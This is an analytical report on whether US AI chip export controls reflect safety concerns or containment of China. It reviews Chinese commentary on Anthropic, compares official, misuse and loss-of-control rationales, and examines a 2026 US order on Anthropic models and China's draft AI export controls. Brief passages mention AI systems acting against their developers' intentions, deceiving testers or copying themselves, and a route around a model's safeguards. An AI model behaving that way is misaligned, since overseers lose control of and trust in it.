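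Only the Coinlive version includes the passage on safety. In it, the commentator calls safety Anthropic's "selling point" and says the intended buyer, apart from corporate customers, is the US government. OpenAI had won a place in Stargate, the large AI project backed by the White House, and Anthropic had not. According to the commentator, Amodei took a hard line on China because officials in Washington would understand it and might reward it.

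The commentator offers little evidence for this claim about motive, and some of that evidence counts against it. The commentator notes that Amodei was almost the only founder of an AI company to support a California safety bill that most of Silicon Valley opposed. California's governor, a Democrat, then refused to sign it. Supporting an unpopular bill was an unlikely way to seek favor with either party. The commentator also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by writing both that DeepSeek had 50,000 smuggled chips and that the controls were working, but Amodei's count included legally exported H20s.

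### Fudan University on Anthropic's interests

By June 2026, Anthropic had published *2028*, its May paper on competition with China, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treated *2028* as lobbying. Its reporters wrote that Anthropic wanted to make Chinese companies look dependent on American chips and models, to weaken them with Washington's help, and to sell more abroad. They noted that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's. The article accuses Anthropic of hiding a commercial interest behind national strategy, and does not discuss safety.

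The most careful Chinese analysis of safety language is *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University's center for AI governance. They compared Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* with Anthropic's statement on the June order. They set out to explain the commercial and political considerations behind Amodei's proposals, and what the order revealed about the gap between companies' safety claims and their interests.

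On the commercial side, they argue that warnings of catastrophe help sell Anthropic to investors as the company that can manage the danger. Amodei also wanted independent testers to examine every model above a certain level of computing power. Anthropic already paid for such testing, so a legal requirement would cost it little and could give it an advantage over startups, universities and open-source developers, which would bear a much heavier burden.

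The point about investors is plausible, but the one about universities is weaker, because Amodei proposed a compute threshold and few organizations would reach a high one. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, for example, would have covered at most 15 companies. A test required only of the largest models would mainly affect Anthropic's largest competitors, who can also afford it.

Amodei proposed to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use. Yao and Guo argue that the danger of such weapons crosses borders, so a framework truly meant for long-term human safety would ban them everywhere. They conclude that he had turned AI safety into a matter of American domestic security and so moved closer to President Trump's "America First" policy.

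This argument rests on a mismatch between a stated aim and an actual proposal, and it has some force. Amodei offered people outside the United States less protection than Americans. But he still wanted courts or other overseers to have authority over autonomous weapons used abroad. He may also have been concerned about a particular danger at home, that a government would turn these weapons on its own citizens.

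Yao and Guo also read Amodei's support for export controls as an attempt to repair Anthropic's relations with the administration. But Amodei had publicly attacked the administration's decision to ease sales of the H200, and a company that wanted to please the White House on chips would have praised the decision or kept quiet.

In their view, the June order then showed that closeness to the state does not protect a company. Anthropic had linked itself to American strategy, and the government still forced it to shut down two models worldwide. They read the company's reply, that the flaw was narrow and that other models could do the same, as an attempt to protect its reputation before a share sale. They are probably right, but a company that thought the flaw was minor would have given the same reply.

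Despite their suspicion, Yao and Guo do not claim that Anthropic's fears are false. They write that safety claims and commercial interests "can reinforce each other", which leaves open the possibility that Anthropic believes its safety claims and also profits from them.

Two days later, Yao and four colleagues published a sharper analysis, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share sale on June 1, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. On June 4 it called for the leading laboratories to be able to slow or pause together, under conditions that would in practice require both American and Chinese participation. On June 9 it released two new frontier models. The Fudan team also notes that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic reportedly sent engineers to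 help the National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations.

The last point is the most serious for anyone who presents AI safety as a universal cause. The timing of the share sale is weaker evidence, because companies that raise money often publish a lot. Amodei later explained his absence in 2023 by saying that models were then too weak for a pause to teach researchers much. The team also draws much of its suspicion from Americans. It cites David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt open-source rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

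The Fudan team warns that corporate calls for a pause risk becoming instruments of geopolitical competition. Sacks and Altman did not accuse Anthropic of trying to contain China; the team added that idea. The team analyzes a pause in research, which Anthropic said should bind American and Chinese laboratories alike, and does not show that the stated purpose of the chip controls is false.

### From the mismatch to the pretext claim

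The pieces of a stronger argument are all public. Put together, they give this inference:

1. BIS's chip rules name China's military, weapons and surveillance as dangers, and do not name AI that its developers cannot control.
2. Prominent safety advocates who support the rules write about keeping the United States or the democracies in the lead.
3. The rules bind China as a country, however carefully a Chinese laboratory tests its models.
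4. Safety is therefore not the aim, and people who call the controls a safety measure are providing cover for containment.

BIS's announcements support the first step. The subtitle of *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives the purpose as addressing "National Security Concerns Posed by PRC Military Modernization". In May 2025, CCID, a Chinese think tank for the electronics industry, translated the main parts of the diffusion rule into Chinese for government departments. Its *人工智能扩散框架* (2025) includes BIS's statement that the wider controls were necessary to protect American national security and foreign policy interests.

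None of the Chinese texts above uses these materials to complete the inference. The table shows how near each comes.

| Source | Author or institution | What the stated reason is said to hide | Use of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of 2022 to 2025 | Foreign and Commerce Ministries | Hegemony or economic rivalry behind "national security" | None |
| Global Times columns, March 2025 | Ding Gang; unsigned, quoting Lü Xiang | Fear of losing the lead behind the "AI threat" | None |
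| Article of April 2026 | Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Competition merged with safety and security | Notes that official priorities changed, but does not allege insincerity |
| Commentary on Amodei's 2025 essay | Anonymous | A wish for government business behind "safety" | Contrasts Amodei's humane goals with his "unipolar" world |
| Article on *2028* | Science and Technology Daily | Commercial interest behind national strategy | None |
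| First analysis of June 2026 | Yao Xu and Guo Borui, Fudan University | Commercial and political interests alongside safety | Contrasts a universal aim with limits that favor Americans |

The claim that AI safety is a pretext for the controls is therefore less common than English-language summaries of Chinese opinion might suggest. Chinese critics often allege a hidden purpose, but usually one behind "national security", because that is the justification BIS gave. BIS did not present the chip rules as protection against misaligned AI, so the ministries had no such claim to expose. The official line had not changed by July 2026, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, China's Commerce Ministry called the threat "AI hegemonism" and did not mention safety as a cover.

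The inference deserves an answer even if few people have written it down. It is weak mainly at its first step, because an agency gives the reasons its statute allows. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), BIS kept to the terms of the 2018 export control law and said the diffusion rule served "key U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", but an official who privately feared misaligned AI would have had to write much the same sentence.

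The law is only part of the explanation, since "national security" is broad enough to include a disaster caused by a runaway AI system. BIS's rules also cover non-experts using AI to build weapons, a danger that safety advocates stress. So the first step holds for loss of control but not for safety as a whole. BIS's silence is also not evidence about people outside the government, since they did not write the rules.

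The conclusion also rests on judging the honesty of a policy's supporters by the policy's official aim. A doctor can sincerely support a fuel tax because she wants cleaner air, even if the finance ministry raised it for revenue and never mentioned health. Likewise, a researcher can support the chip controls to gain time for alignment work, even if BIS is concerned only with military uses.

The second step raises a different problem for the pretext claim, because a pretext has to hide a motive and Amodei stated his openly. He wrote in January 2025 that the vital purpose of export controls was to keep democratic countries ahead. The anonymous Chinese commentator was shocked that he would use the word "unipolar" so "nakedly". Critics can fairly say that he wants to contain China's government, but not that he conceals it, at least in that essay, where he did not claim that the controls would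 make AI easier to align. The charge would better fit someone who presented the controls to a Chinese audience purely as a precaution against accidents.

The third step holds despite these replies. No Chinese laboratory can qualify to buy the most advanced chips by passing a safety test, so Chinese readers have good reason to doubt that the controls are a safety measure in the ordinary sense. A supporter can say that limiting chips lowers the danger anyway, but that is a claim about effects, and Chinese readers can dispute it without judging anyone's sincerity.

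### Su and Jia on the comparison with nuclear weapons

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of International and Public Affairs, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that comparing AI with nuclear technology is misleading, and that this "trap" can lead sincere people to support harmful policies. Their examples include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who wants governments to control advanced AI as they control nuclear technology, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who proposed an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

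Su and Jia accept that AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, might cause a catastrophe, and arrived during a contest between great powers. But they think these similarities are superficial. Each technology stands out from the others of its time, and people treat the two as alike just because both are exceptional.

They then set out three differences:

- AI spreads more easily. Nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has a few definite uses, whereas AI has grown through open research and gains its value from many different applications.
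- Its dangers are harder to know. With nuclear technology, regulators understand the danger but may not know who has the material. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can predict what the danger will be or where it will appear. Su and Jia call this "shared ignorance" (共同无知).
- Its governance is more varied. Nuclear control relies on a central authority and strict limits on access, while countries already regulate AI through many different and overlapping systems.

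They use these differences to identify two errors. The first is treating AI as a disruptive technology like the bomb, which makes every question about it a security question and pushes research into secrecy. The second is seeing the United States and China as a new version of the United States and the Soviet Union. The American and Chinese economies depend on each other, whereas the Cold War rivals hardly traded, and other countries matter more now than they did then. A treaty modeled on the nuclear one might even speed up a race, because countries would remember how the nuclear treaty limited latecomers and would hurry to develop AI before new rules arrived.

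Su and Jia use the diffusion rule to show where such thinking leads. They describe it as an attempt to use Cold War arms control methods to build a "technology blockade circle" of friendly countries. They argue that blockades push the target to develop its own technology. They cite DeepSeek as an example, though they say it does not necessarily prove that China has broken through the American controls. They also think DeepSeek's decision to publish its model shows that a blockade cannot work.

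They exaggerate when they write that the rule cut China off from all cloud computing services. BIS placed no new limits on the use of models through an app, and Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centers.

The larger difficulty is that chips resemble nuclear material more closely than AI as a whole does. Su and Jia write that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and complex plants, which inspectors can watch, while AI relies on algorithms, data and computing power, which spread more easily. That is true of algorithms, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. Su and Jia themselves note that computing power became a bottleneck with the rise of large language models, and they recommend that governments control the important components through which AI spreads, not its final forms. An American official could cite that recommendation in defense of the chip controls.

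Su and Jia's most useful contribution to the dispute over motives is a distinction from research on historical analogies. Some people draw lessons from a past case because they believe it resembles the present, while others already know which policy they want and choose a past case that supports it. Su and Jia find both in the debate on AI. They accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison to mobilize voters and justify a hard line on China, but they don't accuse Bengio of this.

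They do not offer a way to tell the two apart, but one test is whether people who compare AI to nuclear weapons also want strict limits on laboratories at home, as they should if they really think AI is that dangerous. Bengio passes, because he wants controls on the development of advanced AI in general. Amodei, who made the comparison with North Korea, passes in part. He supports mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous American models, but he also wants American companies to keep developing AI.

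Su and Jia want experts to reduce public fear, partly because frightened citizens can push governments toward more aggressive foreign policies. They suggest comparing AI with electricity or the internet, and keeping discussion of superintelligence from crowding out present problems. Their advice depends on the view that people exaggerate the danger. As evidence, they point out that AI had not yet caused a major crisis, and that expert warnings had alarmed the public more than any real disaster had. But the same was true of nuclear power before its first major accident. A safety advocate would reply that experts should warn people before a disaster, and that calming them is a mistake if the warning is right.

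### Chinese experts who take the danger seriously

Even hostile Chinese commentators sometimes accept that Anthropic believes what it says. In August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, asked how a company "convinced that it was saving humanity" had come to stand for surveillance and hegemony. The question accuses Anthropic of arrogance more than deceit. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a similar reaction to the Pentagon dispute, which says that power will crush "idealists like Anthropic" who try to balance commerce and ethics.

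In *超越二元论* (2025), Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University's School of International Studies, classifies relations between countries over AI by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it. This gives four kinds of relationship: regulation and prevention, joint development, competitive confrontation, and cautious separation. Governments or companies that judge the level of risk differently also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take, which causes friction. On this view, Washington and Beijing could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same chips.

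Several leading Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects the views of three of them. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China and heads Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress in both would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph.

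These scientists spoke mostly in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to impress foreigners, according to Logogram. It adds that experts in China avoid contradicting the party's settled policies, and that some may want to appear farsighted. The statements it collects are about the dangers of AI, not chip exports, so they do not show that any of the three supports the American controls.

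Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, gives the clearest sign that a Chinese expert takes Western concern as sincere. In 2021 he and six colleagues wrote about how to keep advanced AI under control. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organization, calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, meaning that he favored speeding up work on defenses rather than slowing AI down.

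## Whether the two sets of reasons call for the same controls

If BIS and the safety advocates wanted the same protection, their reasons should lead to much the same rule, one that applies to the same companies, allows the same exceptions and ends under the same conditions. Comparing the rules doesn't require judging who is sincere, because anyone can read what a rule requires.

Dario Amodei, one of the advocates, wants to keep decisive power from China's government, which calls for almost the same control as BIS's military case. Advocates who fear misuse or loss of control need a different one. The table lists what each concern would require and marks where its supporters don't say.

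| Question | Official case | Misuse case | Loss-of-control case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Stronger Chinese forces, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance; since December 2024 also weapons made by non-experts | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | AI systems that act against their developers' intentions |
| Who causes it | Mainly the Chinese state | Anyone who obtains a capable model | Any developer, including American ones |
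| Developers to bind | Those in China and their foreign subsidiaries | All who build powerful models | All at the frontier; Lifland would start with American ones |
| Relief for good safety practice | Silent. BIS gives relief for ownership, location, supply and security | Amodei would let a model that passes independent tests be released, but is silent on chips for a Chinese lab that passes | Audited limits on computing could replace refusal, if both countries agreed |
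| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Silent in the chip rules; exempt in the diffusion rule | More dangerous, because users can remove the safeguards | Mostly silent |
| What would end the control | Silent, except that BIS promised in 2022 to adopt an international control if one appeared | Silent on an end point; the control gives defenders time | High confidence in alignment, or an agreement that both sides can check |

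### Refusing a whole country

The military case explains the rules of 2022 to 2024 well. If the danger comes from the Chinese state, and sellers cannot tell which companies supply it, the rules have to cover the whole country. Safety tests would not help, since a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to an army than one that does not. There would also be no reason to limit American developers.

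The fit is poorer for open-weight models. The Chinese army can download any model an American company publishes, without buying any chips. Even so, BIS exempted published models from the diffusion rule.

Fear of losing control of AI leads to a different rule, one that treats developers the same wherever they are. If a company in San Francisco and another in Hangzhou each planned to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, someone with this fear would ask both the same questions, such as whether the model deceives its testers or can copy itself. BIS proposed such questions in 2024, but only for American developers. Under the chip rules, only the San Francisco company can buy the best chips, regardless of how either company answers. American companies are also ahead, so an uncontrollable system would probably appear in the United States first.

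BIS can be partly excused for not limiting what American companies train at home, because export law covers only exports. Congress or another agency would have to set those limits, so their absence is evidence about the priorities of the US government as a whole, but only weak evidence about those of BIS.

BIS could offer Chinese companies relief in return for verified safety, but verification is hard. American inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in Hangzhou, and nobody can test a model before it exists, so BIS would have to judge a developer by its earlier models and its promises. Some earlier models can be tested remotely, as when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 without China's help because DeepSeek had published the weights. BIS already accepts written promises from Chinese chip buyers about who will use their data centers, and those promises are no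 easier to check than promises about testing. Weak verification is a reason to limit such relief, but it does not explain why the rules offer none.

### How far the fear of misuse is shared

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and safety advocates both fear that AI will help untrained people build biological or chemical weapons. In the diffusion rule, BIS connected this danger with AI agents, which can operate digital and physical systems. It wrote that agents let laypeople write code or use scientific tools that previously required specialized skills, and many safety advocates would agree.

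The two sides agree less about remedies. Chip controls delay a Chinese laboratory in training a dangerous model. Once the model exists, a small group that wants to misuse it needs a copy and enough computing power to run it, which is far less than training takes. Stopping the group from getting a copy would require other measures, including tests before release, protection of the weights against theft, and limits on publication. The diffusion rule included only one of these, protection of the weights.

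A Chinese model that stays on its developer's servers behind strong safeguards poses less risk of misuse than an equally capable American model that anyone can download. Yet US export controls stop only the Chinese developer from buying the best chips.

Fear of misuse is a reason to delay laboratories that publish their model weights and skip tests for dangerous capabilities. Many Chinese laboratories appear to have done both in 2025, according to Anthropic's figures. But BIS's rules don't treat a laboratory better once it changes these practices. A control designed to prevent misuse would, and that would give other laboratories a reason to change too.

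### The conditions for buying an H200

BIS had a good opportunity to ask for safety measures in January 2026, when it made it possible to sell the Nvidia H200 to China. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and BIS was already setting conditions for sales that covered American supply, chip testing and customer screening.

None of the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized in the preamble concerns the safety of the models that buyers will train, and the required laboratory tests cover only the chips. Only one condition mentions training. It requires a data center that receives the chips to limit the computing services it sells, "including AI model training and inference", so that unauthorized customers cannot use them. This restricts who may train a model but sets no requirements for what the model can do or how its developer tests it.

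BIS could have required any buyer that trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to share the results of tests for biological and cyber abilities, or to keep the weights private. The work would have been manageable, since BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year. But China's government might have forbidden its companies to agree, and American officials might have found it awkward to demand tests from Chinese companies that they did not demand from American ones.

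These conditions are better evidence of official priorities than the preambles. The 2018 export control law gives officials a reason to write about weapons and armies when they justify a rule. It explains the conditions less well, because BIS could have defended a test for biological weapons abilities as a national security measure in the ordinary sense.

### An order based on nationality

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence for the view that BIS acts on dangerous abilities. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed letter", which the government uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license. Anthropic believed the government issued the order because of a way around Fable's safeguards. If so, officials were reacting to what a model could do.

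But the controls drew the line by nationality. Anthropic had said that the letter did not specify the security concern. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays the account of Reuters, which obtained the letter. According to that account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The warning does not specify which of the models' abilities they would exploit.

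Lutnick's stated worry was spies from a few rival states, but he ordered Anthropic to block foreigners everywhere, which was a much broader control than that danger called for. A control based on the danger would have restricted the risky functions for everyone until Anthropic repaired the safeguards, or required checks on each user's identity and purpose. Because Anthropic cut off Americans as well, the order briefly and accidentally had the reach that a fear of misuse would justify.

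The way the order ended is closer to the safety case. The letter was to apply until BIS replaced or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The department first allowed release to certain trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. It then lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, as Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) attributes the decision to improved safeguards.

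If that account is right, an American company won relief in 18 days by improving its safety practices. The evidence is limited because the department did not publish its reasons, but it suggests that officials can use export controls to get a developer to improve its safeguards. They have not offered Chinese chip buyers relief on similar terms.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own AI export controls on October 16, 2026, and its officials mentioned loss of control when explaining the proposal. China's Commerce Ministry (2026) published it with the science ministry as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the list of those that companies cannot export or need a license to export. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries took comments until November 15. Until the final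 list takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology.

In a question-and-answer text released the same day, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave two main reasons for the AI controls. The first was to keep AI *anquan* (safe or secure) and controllable. The spokesperson said that some of the listed technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and might endanger both China and humanity if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them. The aim was to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The second reason was to encourage open-source development and cooperation.

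The spokesperson also used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), about all 40 technologies together. These include solar cells, which can't act on their own, so the word there probably means technology that spreads beyond the state's reach. The sentence about human control is closer to what safety advocates mean by loss of control. BIS's rules on chips for China contain no similar statement.

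Some of the draft's measures fit these reasons because they address misuse directly. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a license for technology that helps find software flaws.

The tests for large models are harder to explain as protection against misuse. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, lists them. Apart from a separate rule on training data, a model's core technology needs a license if the model meets any one of three conditions:

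- Its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train it, the same number BIS chose in the diffusion rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

A model's size is a rough sign of how dangerous it is, but its rank among other models is a poor one. A model that can help design a virus can still do so after ten better models appear. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Safety could justify this if everyone can already get something better, because the control would then stop nobody. But rank doesn't show whether the ten better models are public or private, and it measures China's competitive position more directly than it measures risk.

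The thresholds for AI agents relate more closely to the fear of losing control, because they measure how much a system can do by itself. One covers technology that can split a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 90 percent success on each step. If failures were independent, an agent that just met this standard would finish all 20 steps about 12 percent of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12). So the threshold could cover fairly ordinary products, and Rong expects it to affect office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu when the companies transfer them abroad.

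The rules for open-weight models fit the stated fear of misuse least well. The ministries exempt technology that is already public, and companies that want to publish more would get an automatic license almost as soon as they apply. In Rong's examples, the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt even though both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. So is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is smaller but ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit but does not qualify, because Baidu kept it private.

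A Chinese developer would therefore need an ordinary license to install a private frontier model at one foreign company, but could publish a model for the whole world with hardly any review. Publication is the hardest way of spreading a model to reverse, and it gives terrorists access along with everyone else. But the exemption serves the ministry's other aim of encouraging open source, and Beijing appears to have weighed that aim against the security risk. In July, the research firm Trivium China discussed reported talks about export controls between the ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. It described a government trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models with security risk.

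| Provision of the draft | As protection against misuse or loss of control | As a way to keep Chinese technology |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on technology for AI-written malware | Good fit | Partial fit |
| Ban on models trained on China's "core data" | Good fit only if the data is dangerous | Good fit |
| License for models of a certain size or rank | Partial fit | Good fit |
| Automatic license to publish a model | Poor fit | Poor fit; it serves the separate aim of openness |
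| No control on use through apps and programming interfaces | Good fit, because the developer keeps the safeguards in place | Good fit, because the developer keeps the weights |
| Registration when a foreigner takes control of a technology's owner | Poor fit, unless the new owner is less careful | Good fit |

The rule on foreign owners follows the case of Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong considers the case an important cause of the new controls. She calls the listed technologies "core national assets", writes that China now puts technological sovereignty first, and describes the list as a bargaining chip in talks on AI governance. Chinese analysts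 quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also mention preventing the outflow of core technologies.

The solar technologies in the same announcement support this reading. The spokesperson justified listing them by pointing to the use of solar power in space, defense and unmanned equipment. One of the listed items is the engineering of production lines that make at least 30,000 metric tons of polysilicon a year. American officials could reply that China is now overstretching the concept of national security, as Chinese ministries have accused them of doing since 2022.

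Good safety practice does not seem to earn companies looser controls in China either. Companies do get easier treatment for installing a model on their own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk more controllable, and this is a sensible precaution against theft. But the announcement mainly requires companies to register the buyer, destination, purpose and price, and does not list safety tests among the required information. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a state media post saying that both companies had completed registration by October 22, which left six days, enough to check a form but little time for a safety review.

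Unlike the American chip rules, the draft names no country as its target, and the spokesperson said so explicitly. But it is not entirely neutral, since members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, would get more help and convenience. In January 2025 the Foreign Ministry had criticized the United States for dividing countries into tiers.

BIS gave military reasons for its early chip rules and designed them to match. China's ministry put safety first among its reasons, but the controls it proposed mostly depend on who owns a technology and how much competitive value it has. The ministry may be sincere about human control, but its proposal shows that a government can cite human control in the official case for an export control even when few of the provisions depend on it.

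### Benefits that officials did not intend

The chip controls could make an AI catastrophe less likely even if BIS cares only about China's army, just as wartime gasoline rationing meant to supply an army also reduces road deaths. This is the best reply to the comparison above, because it makes the mismatch between the official and safety-based reasons irrelevant to whether the controls work.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay from the newsletter Silicon Ranch, argues that export controls reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) because they slow the spread of powerful AI, which becomes more dangerous as it spreads. On this view, the controls have the same effect whether their supporters are safety researchers, protectionists or people who regard China as an enemy. The author admits that people who agree that few should control powerful AI will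 still disagree about who those few should be.

The case for reducing the number of laboratories is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. With fewer laboratories, there are fewer places from which a dangerous model can leak. But if a single reckless laboratory is enough to cause a loss of control, having fewer laboratories helps only if the reckless one is removed or the remaining ones use the time gained to be more careful.

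The author also doubts that safety requires limits on Chinese frontier models, because models at the time seemed well below the level of real danger. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview make that judgment look out of date, but the essay's proposal is still useful as a test. Under it, the United States would stop selling chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. Unlike a chip seller whose chips are already in China, a cloud provider can watch for suspicious activity and cut off a customer.

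Someone designing export controls to prevent misuse of AI or loss of control over it would have had reason to restrict chip sales more tightly than monitored rental. During 2026 BIS moved in the opposite direction, easing sales of the H200 and then restricting remote access. License conditions might still add monitoring, though, and rented chips can be as useful to an army as owned ones.

Relying on an unintended benefit is risky because officials may end the policy that produces it without considering the loss. Wartime gasoline rationing can reduce road deaths, for example, but officials lift it when the war ends without asking whether deaths will rise. BIS eased sales of the H200 to support American leadership in AI, and the preamble to its rule does not estimate how much time for safety work might be lost.

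## Whether safety advocates shaped the rules

Researchers with links to the AI safety movement helped design the chip controls of October 2022, but the officials who adopted the controls mostly explained them as a way to stay ahead of China. Chinese critics who call the safety reasons a pretext have a stronger case if the rules came from military and industrial rivalry and the safety reasons were added later, though those reasons could still be sincere. Their case is weaker if fear of catastrophe helped produce the rules, because advocates who defend the rules on that ground are then describing part of how they came about.

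### Older motives, 2017 to 2020

American officials were restricting Chinese technology companies before the Biden administration took up AI chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces this shift to the 2017 National Security Strategy, in which the first Trump administration described China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. In 2019 the administration stopped the Chinese company Huawei from buying American technology without a license. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the restriction had little effect. Companies argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports.

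In 2020 the Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule to close that gap, so that TSMC in Taiwan could no longer freely make chips for Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Jake Sullivan, who became President Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that the Trump administration had "pioneered this kind of choke point technology restriction" and that his own team took it forward.

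In the same years, technology companies told Washington that it was in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that rules on technologies such as facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

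Altman wanted money and Zuckerberg wanted to avoid regulation. Their warnings may have made officials more willing to act against China, but the warnings are not evidence that business wanted chip controls. Nvidia, which had a lot of Chinese revenue to lose, opposed the controls. A former senior Commerce Department official told The Wire China, "They wanted no line to be drawn."

### From think tanks to the White House, 2018 to 2022

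The idea of governing AI through computing power has a separate history among people who worried about the technology itself. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of the chip controls, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Jack Clark, who contributed to that report, later co-founded Anthropic. The essay presents the idea as one of two main sources of the controls, along with Washington's interest in technological chokepoints.

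Two institutions helped bring such proposals to the government. At CSET, a Georgetown research center, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports that called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls in 2021. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that his colleagues had found a chokepoint in the supply chain and that the Trump administration had shown how to use it. By 2021, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had all joined the Biden administration.

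This is the best evidence of outside influence, because the same people wrote the proposals and then worked on the policy. It is less clear that they were safety advocates. Matheny had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute, and CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, as Transformer reports. (The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) But the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 history of Biden's China policy, based partly on interviews with former officials, describes CSET's proposals as aimed at keeping chips from China's military. The foundation's concern with catastrophes may therefore not have been the reason for the proposals.

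The Carnegie Endowment also describes these officials' work as technology staff at the National Security Council (NSC). They consulted the Pentagon, the White House science office and, informally, leading AI companies. They assumed that AI would improve exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. They regarded chip controls as essential to winning a race to AGI. By the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, they had settled on their approach in an internal strategy paper.

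These officials therefore shared safety advocates' belief that AI might soon become enormously powerful, and they concluded that the United States had to build such AI first. Someone who fears losing control of AI could conclude from the same belief that nobody should hurry. The AI companies might have raised safety or commercial concerns through the informal channels, but the Carnegie history does not describe what they told the government.

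President Biden also had wider aims. Former officials told The Wire China that he wanted narrow chip controls and told his staff to "use a scalpel". Four people said he told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

Three weeks before BIS issued the first rule, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

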